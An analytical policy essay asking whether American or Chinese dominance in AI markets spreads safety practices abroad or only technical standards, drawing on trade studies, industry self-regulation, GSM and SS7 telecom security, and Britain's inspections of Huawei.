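# Does market dominance in AI carry safety practices abroad, or only technical standards?

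## The claim that market leaders set the rules for AI

Companies in a few countries, above all the United States and China, sell most of the world's artificial intelligence (AI) chips, models and applications. American officials and many policy analysts believe that the country that wins most of this market will also set the world's AI standards. Some of them expect safety practices, such as testing a model before release or reporting accidents, to spread along with the products. If they are right, a government can do much to make AI safer abroad by promoting exports. If only technical specifications spread this way, more exports will do little to improve safety there.

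The broad form of the claim is official US policy. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025), which makes it a national aim for other countries to adopt American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models". His administration's AI Action Plan, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarised, similarly aims to spread American systems, hardware "and standards throughout the world". Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of America setting "the technological gold standard worldwide", according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*. "Standard" can mean a specification, the most popular product or a high level of quality, and the official statements shift between these meanings.

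### Versions of the claim

David Sacks, speaking as Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made this claim bluntly at an Amazon Web Services event in Washington on June 10, 2025. MeriTalk reported that he wanted American technology to "become the standard" and said market share was the way to measure that. He would count an American share of 80 percent of global compute (the computing power that runs AI) in five years as winning. Five weeks later in Pittsburgh, he applied the same figure to American companies' share of the overall AI market. If Huawei, the Chinese telecom and chip company, had that share instead, it would mean "we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025).

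In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, said that "the metric is market share". He meant share across chips, models and applications, and suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* called this easier said than done, particularly for Chinese systems. At the same event Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, objected that selling American chips to China defeats the purpose, since the chips help to improve Chinese models. Krishnan replied that such sales take revenue away from Huawei. So people who accept the metric can still disagree about policy, because gaining share in chips may reduce share in models.

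Neither Sacks nor Krishnan promised in these remarks that safety would follow. Sacks described a de facto standard, which people follow because most of the market uses it, not because a law requires it. Nor was safety the administration's theme. Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, recalled approvingly in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to move the conversation from safety to opportunity. Kratsios also softened the language of 2025, saying the United States wanted an ecosystem that works with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards" (MLex, *US OSTP head promotes US tech adoption at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Brookings also noticed that Kratsios now offered American products as a route to other countries' "strategic autonomy", while the administration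 kept promoting its American AI Exports Program.

The argument about safety comes from think tanks. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment published a case for exporting American AI to countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. It argues that when American companies build data centres and supply models there, they bring American technical standards with them, which gives Washington a say in those countries' rules on data security, privacy and model safety. The companies also "could help foster beneficial AI norms", such as stronger security requirements for data centres and safeguards against misuse. In Carnegie's view, Washington would also be able to see what others are building and cut off adversaries.

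Carnegie says only that this "could" happen, and it did not rely on the market alone. The same essay urges Washington to ask for commitments in return for its help, including on data-centre security. If a country tightens security because it signed such a commitment, the bargain caused the change, and market share at most gave Washington something to bargain with.

Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Assuring Intelligence* that safety practices can help a country win the market. In Nguyen's account, independent testing, incident reporting and ways to authenticate content reduce buyers' uncertainty. Insurers can then price the risk and procurement officers can defend the purchase, so trusted products earn higher prices and a larger share of serious uses, such as health care and finance. Allied countries adopt the same requirements, which then become global. A country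 could lead this way without having the best models. As the main precedent, Nguyen cites aviation, saying that foreign airlines adopted American safety standards because insurers and partners demanded them.

Nguyen cites OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that manages email and calendars, which spread quickly in January 2026 with no assurance. Within days, researchers found more than 230 malicious add-on packages and ways to hijack the agent, and some businesses have since banned it. The bans fit the idea that distrust limits a product's adoption, but the case also shows that a product can spread quickly before anyone checks it. Nguyen accepts that Chinese AI does well where price matters most, so even on this theory trust is an advantage in only part of the market. Nguyen also points out that the United States has no federal system for tracking AI failures across industries, so despite its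 large sales it has no national practice to export in this respect.

In the last version of this claim, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) warn in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that cheap Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, will entrench Chinese standards. One rule they have in mind is TC260-003. It tells developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than five percent contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that includes political material. Its publishers call it a standard, but most of it describes a routine that developers must carry out, so it is closer to a practice, and it serves censorship as well as safety.

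Wong and Fedasiuk describe three routes by which such rules could spread. Two of them, proposals to international standards bodies and agreements with groups of countries such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, do not depend on market share. They think the third, China's bundling of its rules with infrastructure, matters most. They estimate that Chinese firms' investments and contracts in telecom networks and other digital systems abroad have totalled over $22 billion since 2017, across 106 countries. A ministry that has Huawei equipment in its data centres and a Chinese consultant on site may copy Chinese rules because it is convenient. That is plausible, though the consultant may influence the ministry more than the equipment does.

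The argument about the models themselves has another gap. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of June 4, 1989, and the slant of the training data persists even when someone downloads a model and removes its basic filters. A user in Brazil therefore receives the result of Chinese data screening, but nobody in Brazil has started to screen data. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* agrees that Beijing wants its open models to become the default foundation for the world's applications and hopes to gain influence over norms that way. But Rhodium Group doubts that anyone can lock customers in at this layer, because changing models is much easier than replacing hardware and many companies already run several models at once.

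### Standards and practices

A technical standard is a specification, such as a protocol, file format or interface, that lets products work together or be measured in the same way. A safety practice is something an organisation does repeatedly to find, prevent or disclose harm. Two of Nguyen's proposals illustrate the difference.

A content credential is a cryptographic record of where a picture or video came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC support, provides the technical standard for it. A newspaper in Jakarta that wants other people's software to recognise its photographs must write the credential in the format that the software reads, and the newspaper gains more from using that format as more software reads it.

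The other is incident reporting, which is a practice. Nguyen wants a voluntary national repository for AI failures, with legal protection for those who report. A company in Jakarta that reports a failure gets no comparable benefit from an American company having done so last month. It gets some embarrassment, perhaps a lawsuit, and whatever it learns from the process. A common form for incident reports would again be a standard, and a company could adopt it without ever filing a report.

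This difference in incentives is a good reason to suspect that market dominance spreads technical standards more easily than safety practices. But insurers or large customers might reward reporting enough to make up for its cost.

Three practices bear most directly on AI safety. Evaluation means testing a model before and after release. It includes dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Incident reporting means telling an authority, an affected party or the public that a system caused or nearly caused harm. Safeguards in use are the refusals, monitoring and access limits that apply while people use the model.

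### Who leads the market

Which company leads the market in AI chips depends on what one counts. Nvidia, the American chip designer, supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). In China its lead is thin. Its share of data-centre AI chips there was 34% in the first half of 2026, against Huawei's 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia in China, measured by the chips' rated computing power, during a pause in Nvidia's official exports.

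Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

The United States had passed Sacks's 80 percent mark by the end of 2025 if the measure is who designed the chips. Epoch AI's data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Only Huawei is Chinese, and since its attempts to export AI chips have mostly failed, nearly all of its chips must fall within China's 5 percent. If the measure is who owns the chips, the five American giants are still some way short of 80 percent on their own.

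Hosted models run on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and customers reach them over the internet. The United States leads in the capability of these models. Rhodium Group, using Epoch AI's index of model performance, finds that every model to advance the frontier since 2023 was American, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind. Chinese models can still lead in usage. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, they accounted for 34.25 trillion of the 69 trillion tokens handled in the week of August 3–9, 2026, more than American models, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally*. These figures are a fair guide to what developers looking for low prices choose but a poor guide to worldwide use, because developers on OpenRouter can easily switch to the cheapest model and the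 data exclude everyone who uses a model through its maker's own app.

China is well ahead in open-weight downloads. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Fortune (2026) compared the same Google and Meta figures with Alibaba's own total of more than 3 billion, which includes other platforms. That comparison puts Qwen's lead over Google at about seven to one, but on Hugging Face alone it is about five to one.

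Download counts are also an imperfect measure of how much a model is used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, reaching 1.15 billion cumulative downloads against 723 million by March 2026. The report counts any request to the server that holds a model's files as a download. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that fetches a large model once and serves millions of customers with it adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the total. When Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size and age, two American ones, from OpenAI and Nvidia, had unusually high adoption. The Chinese lead is still real, since it also appears in other measures.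 By February 2026, developers were building 70 percent of new adapted models on Chinese ones.

Different countries lead on different measures because the measures track different things. Compute depends on capital and the supply of advanced chips, which American export controls restrict for China. Marketplace token use depends on price, and people download models that are free and small enough to run. The same customer can also count for both countries. A start-up in Nairobi that ran Qwen on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre would add to America's share of chips and cloud computing and to China's share of models.

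Whether that start-up picks up safety practices from the market leader depends on which leader is meant. Nvidia has little influence over what a model refuses to do. Alibaba made choices about refusals when it trained its model, but the start-up can alter its own copy. A company that hosts its own model keeps the most control, so its market share ought to matter more for safety than the same share in chips or downloads.

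### What would count as evidence

If the claim is correct, then after the leader's products gain market share in a country, organisations there will begin to adopt the leader's home practices for evaluation, reporting or user protection, even though no local law requires it. The evidence would be stronger if countries that buy more from the leader adopted these practices more than similar countries that buy less.

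The condition about law is there because a law would explain the change by itself. This includes a law in another large market, since companies that sell there may find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Contracts and professional contact cause a similar difficulty. If a bank demands a security certificate from every supplier, large or small, the bank's demand explains why the practice spread. Engineers who train together or sit on the same committees may also copy one another, regardless of which company sells the most.

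It would count against the claim if the leader sold widely for years without the practice spreading abroad, or if the practice were just as common where the leader sells little. It would also count against the claim if organisations adopted the practice only when a regulator or buyer insisted, or adopted a policy without changing what they do. Carnegie's version of the claim differs from Nguyen's on timing. Carnegie expects sales to come before the practice, while Nguyen expects a trusted practice to bring in sales.

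Safeguards need a slightly different test, because they can be exported as part of a product. When an American company opens a hosted model to customers in Kenya, its refusals and monitoring apply from the first day, without any Kenyan organisation having to adopt them. This may well make Kenyans safer, depending on whether the safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English and whether the company applies the same limits in Kenya as in the United States.

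## When a seller applies one safety standard everywhere

### Network effects

A telephone is worth more to its owner when more people have telephones. Economists call this a network effect, and it is the main reason a technical standard spreads as its users gain market share. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several forms of it. The effect is direct for telephones, which connect their users to each other, and indirect for personal computers, because software companies write more programs for a type of machine that many people own. It also exists for cars, because owners of an unusual make have trouble finding mechanics, which at first held back the sales of foreign carmakers.

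In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of joining a network expected to have y users. Each new user adds less value than the one before. Buyers have to guess y before they buy, so if they all expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate.

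Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how people choose between competing technologies when each improves as more people adopt it. A few chance events can give one technology an early lead, which attracts more users, and the economy can end up locked in to it even if another would have been better. Ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily reverse this lock-in. Railway track gauges are a familiar example. According to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it.

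This supports part of what American officials say. If American companies sell most of the world's AI systems, other firms have a good reason to build products that work with them. But Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole, while weaker firms tend to favour it. A dominant seller may therefore prefer a private format to a shared standard. Liebowitz and Margolis object that economists have applied the idea of network externalities too freely, since owners and contracts can often deal with the problem. They accept that network effects exist and mostly dispute whether markets fail as a result.

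For most safety practices, v(y) is close to zero. A company's tests find the same errors whether or not other companies run similar ones. A shared accident database is an exception because it becomes more useful as more companies report to it, although a company may be able to read it without contributing. Testing can also benefit from wider use, because if many companies pay for it, more people will learn how to do it and the price may fall. But that benefit depends on how much testing companies do, and a company can sell a great deal while testing very little.

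Some companies' safety efforts can also make it easier for others to be careless. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the American public in the 1980s judged chemical companies as a group, and only people who lived within a few miles of a plant told one company from another. In such an industry, a company that spends money on safety improves the reputation of its careless competitors at no cost to them. Telephones are different, because someone who refuses to buy one gets no such benefit from everyone else's.

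Practices are also hard for buyers to see. A customer finds out within minutes that a file will not open, but a product that nobody tested for rare failures may work well for years. If buyers cannot tell careful sellers from careless ones, they will not pay extra for care, and careful sellers cannot recover their higher costs. Certificates are one way to signal care to buyers. Potoski and Prakash (2009), in *Information Asymmetries as Trade Barriers*, studied ISO 9000, a certificate for quality management, in 140 countries from 1994 to 2004. Countries with more certificates exported more, which suggests that foreign buyers value the assurance.

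### The California and Brussels effects

The best-known theories of how strict rules spread abroad start with a large market that outsiders want to sell in. The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" in 1995, naming it after the state's limits on car exhaust. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) summarises the argument. Carmakers needed to keep selling in California, so they built cars that met its limits. Because large production runs are cheaper, they often built cars for other markets the same way.

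German carmakers helped to spread American emissions limits to Europe, but only after a large buying market had forced them to change. California accounted for half of Germany's car exports to the United States, and by the 1980s the German industry had adapted to the American limits. Having paid for the changes, it did not want to compete at home with dirtier, cheaper imports, so it joined the German environmental movement in lobbying for similar limits in Germany and the rest of the European Community.

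Vogel did not expect this to happen with every rule. California had a very large car market and an environmental lobby strong enough to get strict emissions limits passed. Those limits also applied to the car itself, so an inspector could check them by measuring its exhaust. Looking at a car doesn't reveal how the factory treats its workers, and World Trade Organization rules generally prevent governments from blocking imports because of how they were made. An outsider can use an AI model to check whether it refuses to help build a weapon, somewhat as an inspector measures exhaust. Whether the developer tested the model carefully before release is harder to see from outside, more like conditions in the factory.

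The legal scholar Anu Bradford's "Brussels effect" is similar but has more conditions. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) lists five. The first three are that the European Union has a large consumer market, capable regulators, and a preference for strict rules. The fourth, inelasticity, means that producers cannot easily escape the rule by taking their business elsewhere. The fifth, non-divisibility, means that producers cannot separate what they sell in Europe from what they sell elsewhere, or can do so only at great expense. Under these conditions, companies may follow the European rule worldwide, and other governments may copy it into their own laws. The usual example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, whose standards Apple and Google came to apply globally and which inspired laws in California and Brazil.

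In both theories, a large market has power over producers because of how much it buys. California would have had the same influence over carmakers if it had never made a car. The argument about AI starts instead with America's strength as a seller, and a seller has a harder time insisting on safety. Sellers compete to meet a large market's demand for safer products, but a dominant seller that requires foreign customers to adopt safety practices will lose some of them to competitors, unless they have no alternative. Each customer that leaves reduces the market share that Sacks and Krishnan want to increase.

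Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that China's rules will change what foreign companies sell in the rest of the world, because those companies often make separate products for China already. But they allow that Chinese companies might spread Chinese rules through their own exports. This would happen only if the exporters kept the features that Beijing requires in the products they sell abroad. Likewise, American AI companies will export their safety practices only if they do not find it worthwhile to make a less safe version for foreigners.

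### One version or two

Suppose a company already sells a safe version of its product at home, because the law requires it or customers want it. Abroad, it can sell the same version or develop a cheaper one without the safety features. Let N be the number of units it sells abroad, c the cost of safety per unit, b the extra amount foreign buyers will pay for safety, and F the fixed cost of creating and maintaining a separate version.

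If the company sells the safe version abroad, it spends N × c on safety and gets N × b back from buyers. If it makes a separate version, it avoids this net cost but has to pay F. So it keeps one version when

N(c − b) < F.

Suppose a carmaker sells 200,000 cars abroad, with safety equipment that costs $300 per car and for which foreign buyers will pay only $50 extra. Keeping the equipment in those cars would cost the carmaker a net $250 per car, or $50 million in total. A separate foreign version without it would cost $10 million, so the carmaker removes the equipment. It would do the same at any foreign sales above 40,000 cars.

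The other company runs a hosted AI service with 10 million foreign users, who will pay nothing extra for safety checks. Keeping the checks on for these users costs five cents each, or $500,000 in total, while a separate version without them would cost $5 million. The company therefore keeps the checks on for everyone.

Many carmakers have sold versions with less safety equipment in some countries. AI companies might do the same, because the second result depends on how hard it is to make a separate version. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a company that has to change something basic early in development may need to maintain two sets of technology in parallel, which is expensive. If the safety check is a filter that an engineer can switch off for particular countries, F might be $100,000 instead of $5 million, and the company would then make separate versions even at five cents per user.

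If c is greater than b, each additional sale abroad raises the cost of keeping one version, while F stays the same. With 200 million foreign users instead of 10 million, the hosted service would spend $10 million on its checks abroad and could save $5 million by splitting into two versions. A larger foreign share therefore makes foreigners more likely to get the less safe version, which counts against the claim that market dominance carries safety practices abroad. If b is greater than c, the company sells the safe version whatever its foreign share, because buyers pay for it.

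Some buyers would pay to avoid a safeguard, for instance if it often refuses requests they consider harmless. Then b is negative. If the checks made each of the 10 million users worth 50 cents less to the company, keeping them would cost 10 million × $0.55, or $5.5 million, and the company would sell separate versions even at the original F of $5 million.

The rule leaves out reputation, which can push a company to apply one standard everywhere. In the early to mid-1990s, Nike faced allegations that its suppliers abused their workers. It first denied responsibility, but later began to audit the suppliers and became the first company in its industry to publish a list of their factories, as Greenhill and colleagues recount. Nike had fewer than 25,000 employees, while its suppliers' factories had roughly 700,000 workers, so these changes almost entirely concerned people it did not employ. An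 AI company that removed protections for users in poor countries might face a similar scandal. Siegmann and Anderljung offer a milder example. If European law makes companies label AI-generated content, removing the labels elsewhere could come to look dishonest. They think there is only a modest chance that this concern will keep the labels on worldwide.

To add reputation to the rule, suppose that each unit of the less safe version sold abroad costs the company an expected amount s in lost goodwill at home. The company then keeps one version when N(c − b − s) < F. If s is greater than c − b, it keeps one version however much it sells. Large companies may well have a higher s, because journalists and campaigners watch them more closely. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known chemical companies were more likely to join their industry's safety programme, which fits this idea. I think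 reputation is the most promising way to defend the claim that dominance spreads safety, but it works only if people at home find out what the company sells abroad and care about it.

The law may also be the reason a company sells the same safe product everywhere. A company that expects to pay damages for injuries abroad will count them as a cost of the cheaper version, and the safer version it sells at home could serve as evidence that it knew how to prevent the harm. A foreign government can ban the cheaper version, and the company's own government can forbid the company to export it.

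### Evidence from trade and investment

The discussion so far covers only what the seller puts in its own product. The best cross-country evidence on whether foreign organisations change their own practices comes from environmental management and labour rights.

ISO 14001 is a certificate for environmental management that the International Organization for Standardization introduced in 1996. A certified company has to write an environmental policy, set measurable targets, put a senior manager in charge and pay outside auditors to check its system every year. Most of it describes a practice, although people call it a standard. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (Berliner and Prakash, 2013) cites certification costs of between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

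Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged companies to adopt ISO 14001 if the certificate was already common in their country's main export markets. Greenhill and colleagues describe this link as strong, even after accounting for other domestic and international influences. Here the practice spreads through buyers such as General Motors, Ford and BMW, which require their overseas suppliers to have the certificate.

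Investors can also carry a practice abroad. In *Investing Up* (2007), Prakash and Potoski examined foreign direct investment in 98 countries from 1996 to 2002. More investment went with more certificates only when it came from countries where the certificate was already common; the total amount of foreign investment made no difference. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing a leading company taking its practices abroad, probably because a company can give orders to a factory it owns. The finding fits Carnegie's hopes for American-built data centres better than it fits sales of chips or models, since Nvidia cannot tell its customers how to run their businesses. Even for data centres, the investors' home country must already have the practice.

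Berliner and Prakash later looked at 129 countries from 1997 to 2009 and added corruption as a sign of weak environmental enforcement. They counted certified facilities in each country and year, and controlled for lasting differences between countries. Links to export markets and investors with many certificates led to more certification only where corruption was high. Where corruption was low, the links had no significant effect or a negative one. They argue that a clean company needs a way to prove itself to foreigners if its country has a bad reputation, but not if its country is well governed.

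The labour-rights study by Greenhill and colleagues is especially useful here because it scores countries' laws and practices separately. It covers 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, and the scores are based on reports of 37 types of violation of workers' rights to organise, bargain and strike. For each country, the researchers then averaged the scores of its export destinations, giving more weight to those that bought more from it.

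When the average law score of a country's customers was one point higher, its own law score was about 0.29 points higher three years later. That is a sizeable effect, since the standard deviation of the law scores was only 2.3 points. The effect on practices was 0.13 points after three years and was not significant after one or two. The three-year effect on practices disappeared when the researchers accounted for events that affected all countries in a given year, or for cultural ties and membership of international organisations, but the effect on laws remained.

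Countries with good labour laws might prefer to buy from one another, which would produce the same pattern. To test this, the researchers replaced actual exports with those predicted from distance, income, shared language and similar factors, and the results barely changed. Whom a country sold to mattered for its labour laws, but its total trade and the foreign investment it received had no significant effect.

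In all of these studies, customers or owners influence producers. If the same pattern held in AI, American companies would adopt the practices of their largest foreign customers. None of the studies tests whether a country that imports a lot from a leading seller adopts that seller's practices, which is what the claim about AI predicts.

Governments have tried to speed up change by writing labour rights into trade agreements. Miravet and Martinez (2026) studied 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021 and found that binding labour clauses significantly improved laws but had no discernible effect on practice. Cambodia seems to have done better under its textile agreement with the United States, which ran from 1999 to 2004. It got extra access to the American market in return for enforcing its labour laws, and monitors from the International Labour Organization checked the factories. Compliance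 was imperfect but fairly high, according to research that Greenhill and colleagues cite. Cambodia had a lot to lose because textiles and clothing brought in 80 percent of its export earnings.

### Adoption on paper

Scholars call it decoupling when an organization adopts a rule or certificate on paper without changing what it does. The classic example is Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

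The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members were the market leaders, producing most of the industry's output. They had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. But the codes set no minimum for how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, nobody outside had to verify it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

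King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined were already dirtier than comparable companies, and they then improved more slowly than non-members.

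This does not prove that joining made companies worse. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though few companies joined or left after 1990, so that test had little data to work with. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it. But King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members. They argue that membership can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders.

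By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

ISO 14001 has required outside audits from the start, and several studies that Berliner and Prakash cite found that certified facilities pollute less or comply better with the law. But companies pay their auditors, who reportedly seldom fail them. Potoski and Prakash (2014) also found in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* that the certificate's effect on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are.

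King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, which has its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute could rely on a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to deal with companies that ignored it. It twice gave the commission its private assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

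## Shared protocols in telephone networks and AI agents

Telephone companies around the world use the same protocols because their customers want to call one another. Some of these protocols are decades old, so they are a good test of whether security spreads with a shared specification. AI companies have more recently adopted a common protocol for connecting models to tools, and researchers have begun to measure how many of its users protect their systems.

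### Encryption on mobile phones

European telephone companies developed GSM, the standard for second-generation mobile phones, in the 1980s so that a phone bought in one country would work in others. In 1987 operators from 13 countries agreed to build GSM networks, and the European Community reserved radio frequencies for them. GSM therefore owed its start to agreements and law more than to any company's market share. As more operators joined, equipment became cheaper and travellers could use their phones in more places. These network effects helped make GSM the most widely used mobile standard in the world.

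GSM networks can encrypt the radio link between a phone and the nearest mast to stop people nearby from listening in. They originally had two algorithms for this, A5/1 and A5/2. The designers of A5/2 specified it in secret in the late 1980s and deliberately made it weaker than A5/1, according to *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010). The plan was to sell only A5/2 equipment to Eastern bloc countries, to keep them from getting better encryption.

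The weak algorithm, A5/2, ended up in Western phones too. A phone had to work wherever its owner travelled, so the GSM specifications required every phone to support A5/2, even if its home networks used A5/1.

The weakness built into A5/2 for foreign customers also made phones less secure at home. In *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (2003), Barkan, Biham and Keller showed that an eavesdropper could break A5/2 with a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call. They also showed that calls on networks with stronger encryption were at risk, even if nobody could break the stronger algorithm, because the phones also supported A5/2 and did not use a separate key for each algorithm.

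In *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004), the security group of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, proposed phasing out the A5/2 algorithm. Security specialists at 3GPP, the body that maintains the specifications, then asked their colleagues to stop requiring A5/2 in new phones. They thought withdrawing the algorithm would be much quicker than redesigning phones and networks.

Removing A5/2 still took years, and operators were using it in mid-2006, even in rich countries, according to Osmocom, an open-source project for mobile communications. Phone makers could not easily drop it first, because a phone without A5/2 would have no encryption on a network that offered nothing better. Operators that were slow to upgrade might therefore keep demanding phones that supported it. The need for compatibility, which had helped GSM to spread, also kept its weakest cipher in use.

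A supplier's market share does matter for encryption in one way, through default settings. GSMA's *FS.35 v3.0* (2022), a guide to choosing algorithms, says that the vast majority of operators may never hear of its recommendations. They probably use their suppliers' default algorithms, which gives the suppliers a "crucial role". The default chosen by a company that supplies hundreds of operators, whether good or bad, could therefore affect encryption for all of them.

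### Trust between phone networks

When a Kenyan customer lands in Brazil and turns on a phone, the Brazilian network has to check the customer's account with the Kenyan network, which needs to know where to send calls and texts. Networks have long exchanged such messages through Signalling System 7, or SS7. Its designers assumed that everyone connected to it was a trustworthy telephone company, which was reasonable when most countries had one telephone company, often owned by the state.

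Hundreds of operators now have access to SS7, and some of them rent that access to other businesses. An operator that receives a request about one of its customers often cannot tell from the request alone whether the sender has a good reason for asking. People who get improper access can track phones and intercept calls and texts, including the codes that banks send to confirm payments. The designers of Diameter, which replaced SS7 in 4G networks, kept the assumption that operators trust one another, and the newer protocol has similar weaknesses.

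An operator can protect its customers by checking messages that arrive from other networks and blocking suspicious ones, usually with a signalling firewall. *Signalling Security in Telecom SS7/Diameter/5G* (2018), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that more mature operators had taken basic measures, which gave only basic protection. *Technical report on SS7 vulnerabilities and mitigation measures*, from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, ITU, cites ENISA's survey and another one and concludes that mobile operators "have not really addressed" the problem.

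Most operators had still not invested in a signalling firewall by November 2021, according to Mobilesquared's *The State of the Signaling Firewall Landscape* (2021). All the firewalls surveyed covered the older SS7 protocol, but coverage of newer protocols was lower, at 56 percent for Diameter and a quarter for GTP, which carries mobile data. Just under a fifth of operators believed that their firewall could stop more than 90 percent of attacks. The research carries the name of Mobileum, which sells such firewalls, and the detection rates are the operators' own estimates. Still, a firewall seller has little reason to understate how well firewalls work, and the low coverage of newer protocols fits what ENISA and the ITU had found.

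Operators have a stronger incentive to adopt SS7 than to secure it. An operator that adopts SS7 can immediately exchange calls with the rest of the world, but one that buys a firewall pays for something its customers will probably never notice. ENISA therefore recommended that the European Commission consider minimum security requirements that cover signalling, and that national regulators consider adding signalling problems to their incident reporting rules, according to The Register's *Creaking protocols a threat to EU's telecom infrastructure security* (2018). It also urged standards bodies to address signalling security in 5G while the specifications were still new.

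### Britain's inspections of Huawei

Buyers who distrust a large supplier can inspect what it sells, as Britain did with Huawei, one of the world's largest makers of network equipment. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement between the company and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, which examined the company's products for British networks. The oversight board reported on the centre's work to the government's National Security Adviser.

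Huawei's success in selling equipment abroad created the need for these inspections, but it was a worried customer that asked for them, and Huawei agreed in order to keep selling. Nguyen expects trusted practices to win customers, whereas Huawei had to earn its customers' trust after they were already buying its equipment.

The HCSEC Oversight Board published its most detailed criticism of Huawei in its *Annual Report 2019* (2019). According to the law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, but did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* explains that Huawei's programmers used unsafe functions and suppressed warnings from security tools. The company's build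 process, which turns the code that programmers write into the software that runs on the equipment, was unmanageable, so an inspector could read the code carefully and still not know whether the equipment ran the same code.

The HCSEC Oversight Board wanted to see improvement across several products and versions, because one good build would prove little. According to Converge Digest, in 2020 the board had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its own plan to fix the underlying defects, and inspectors had found a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. The board's seventh report, *Annual Report 2021* (2021), noted "considerable progress" in some areas but "no overall improvement" over three years, as Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* summarised it. By then Huawei had less to gain from satisfying the inspectors, because the British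 government had decided in July 2020, after new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, that operators must remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

These inspections could also have made Huawei's equipment safer in other countries, so that one demanding buyer protected many others. A repair made for Britain would probably reach customers in Kenya or Brazil as well, because keeping a separate, badly written version of network software for them would cost more than it saved. Huawei may have repaired particular flaws everywhere in this way, but there is no good public evidence on how far it did so, and the board's verdict in 2021 suggests that there was not much general improvement to pass on.

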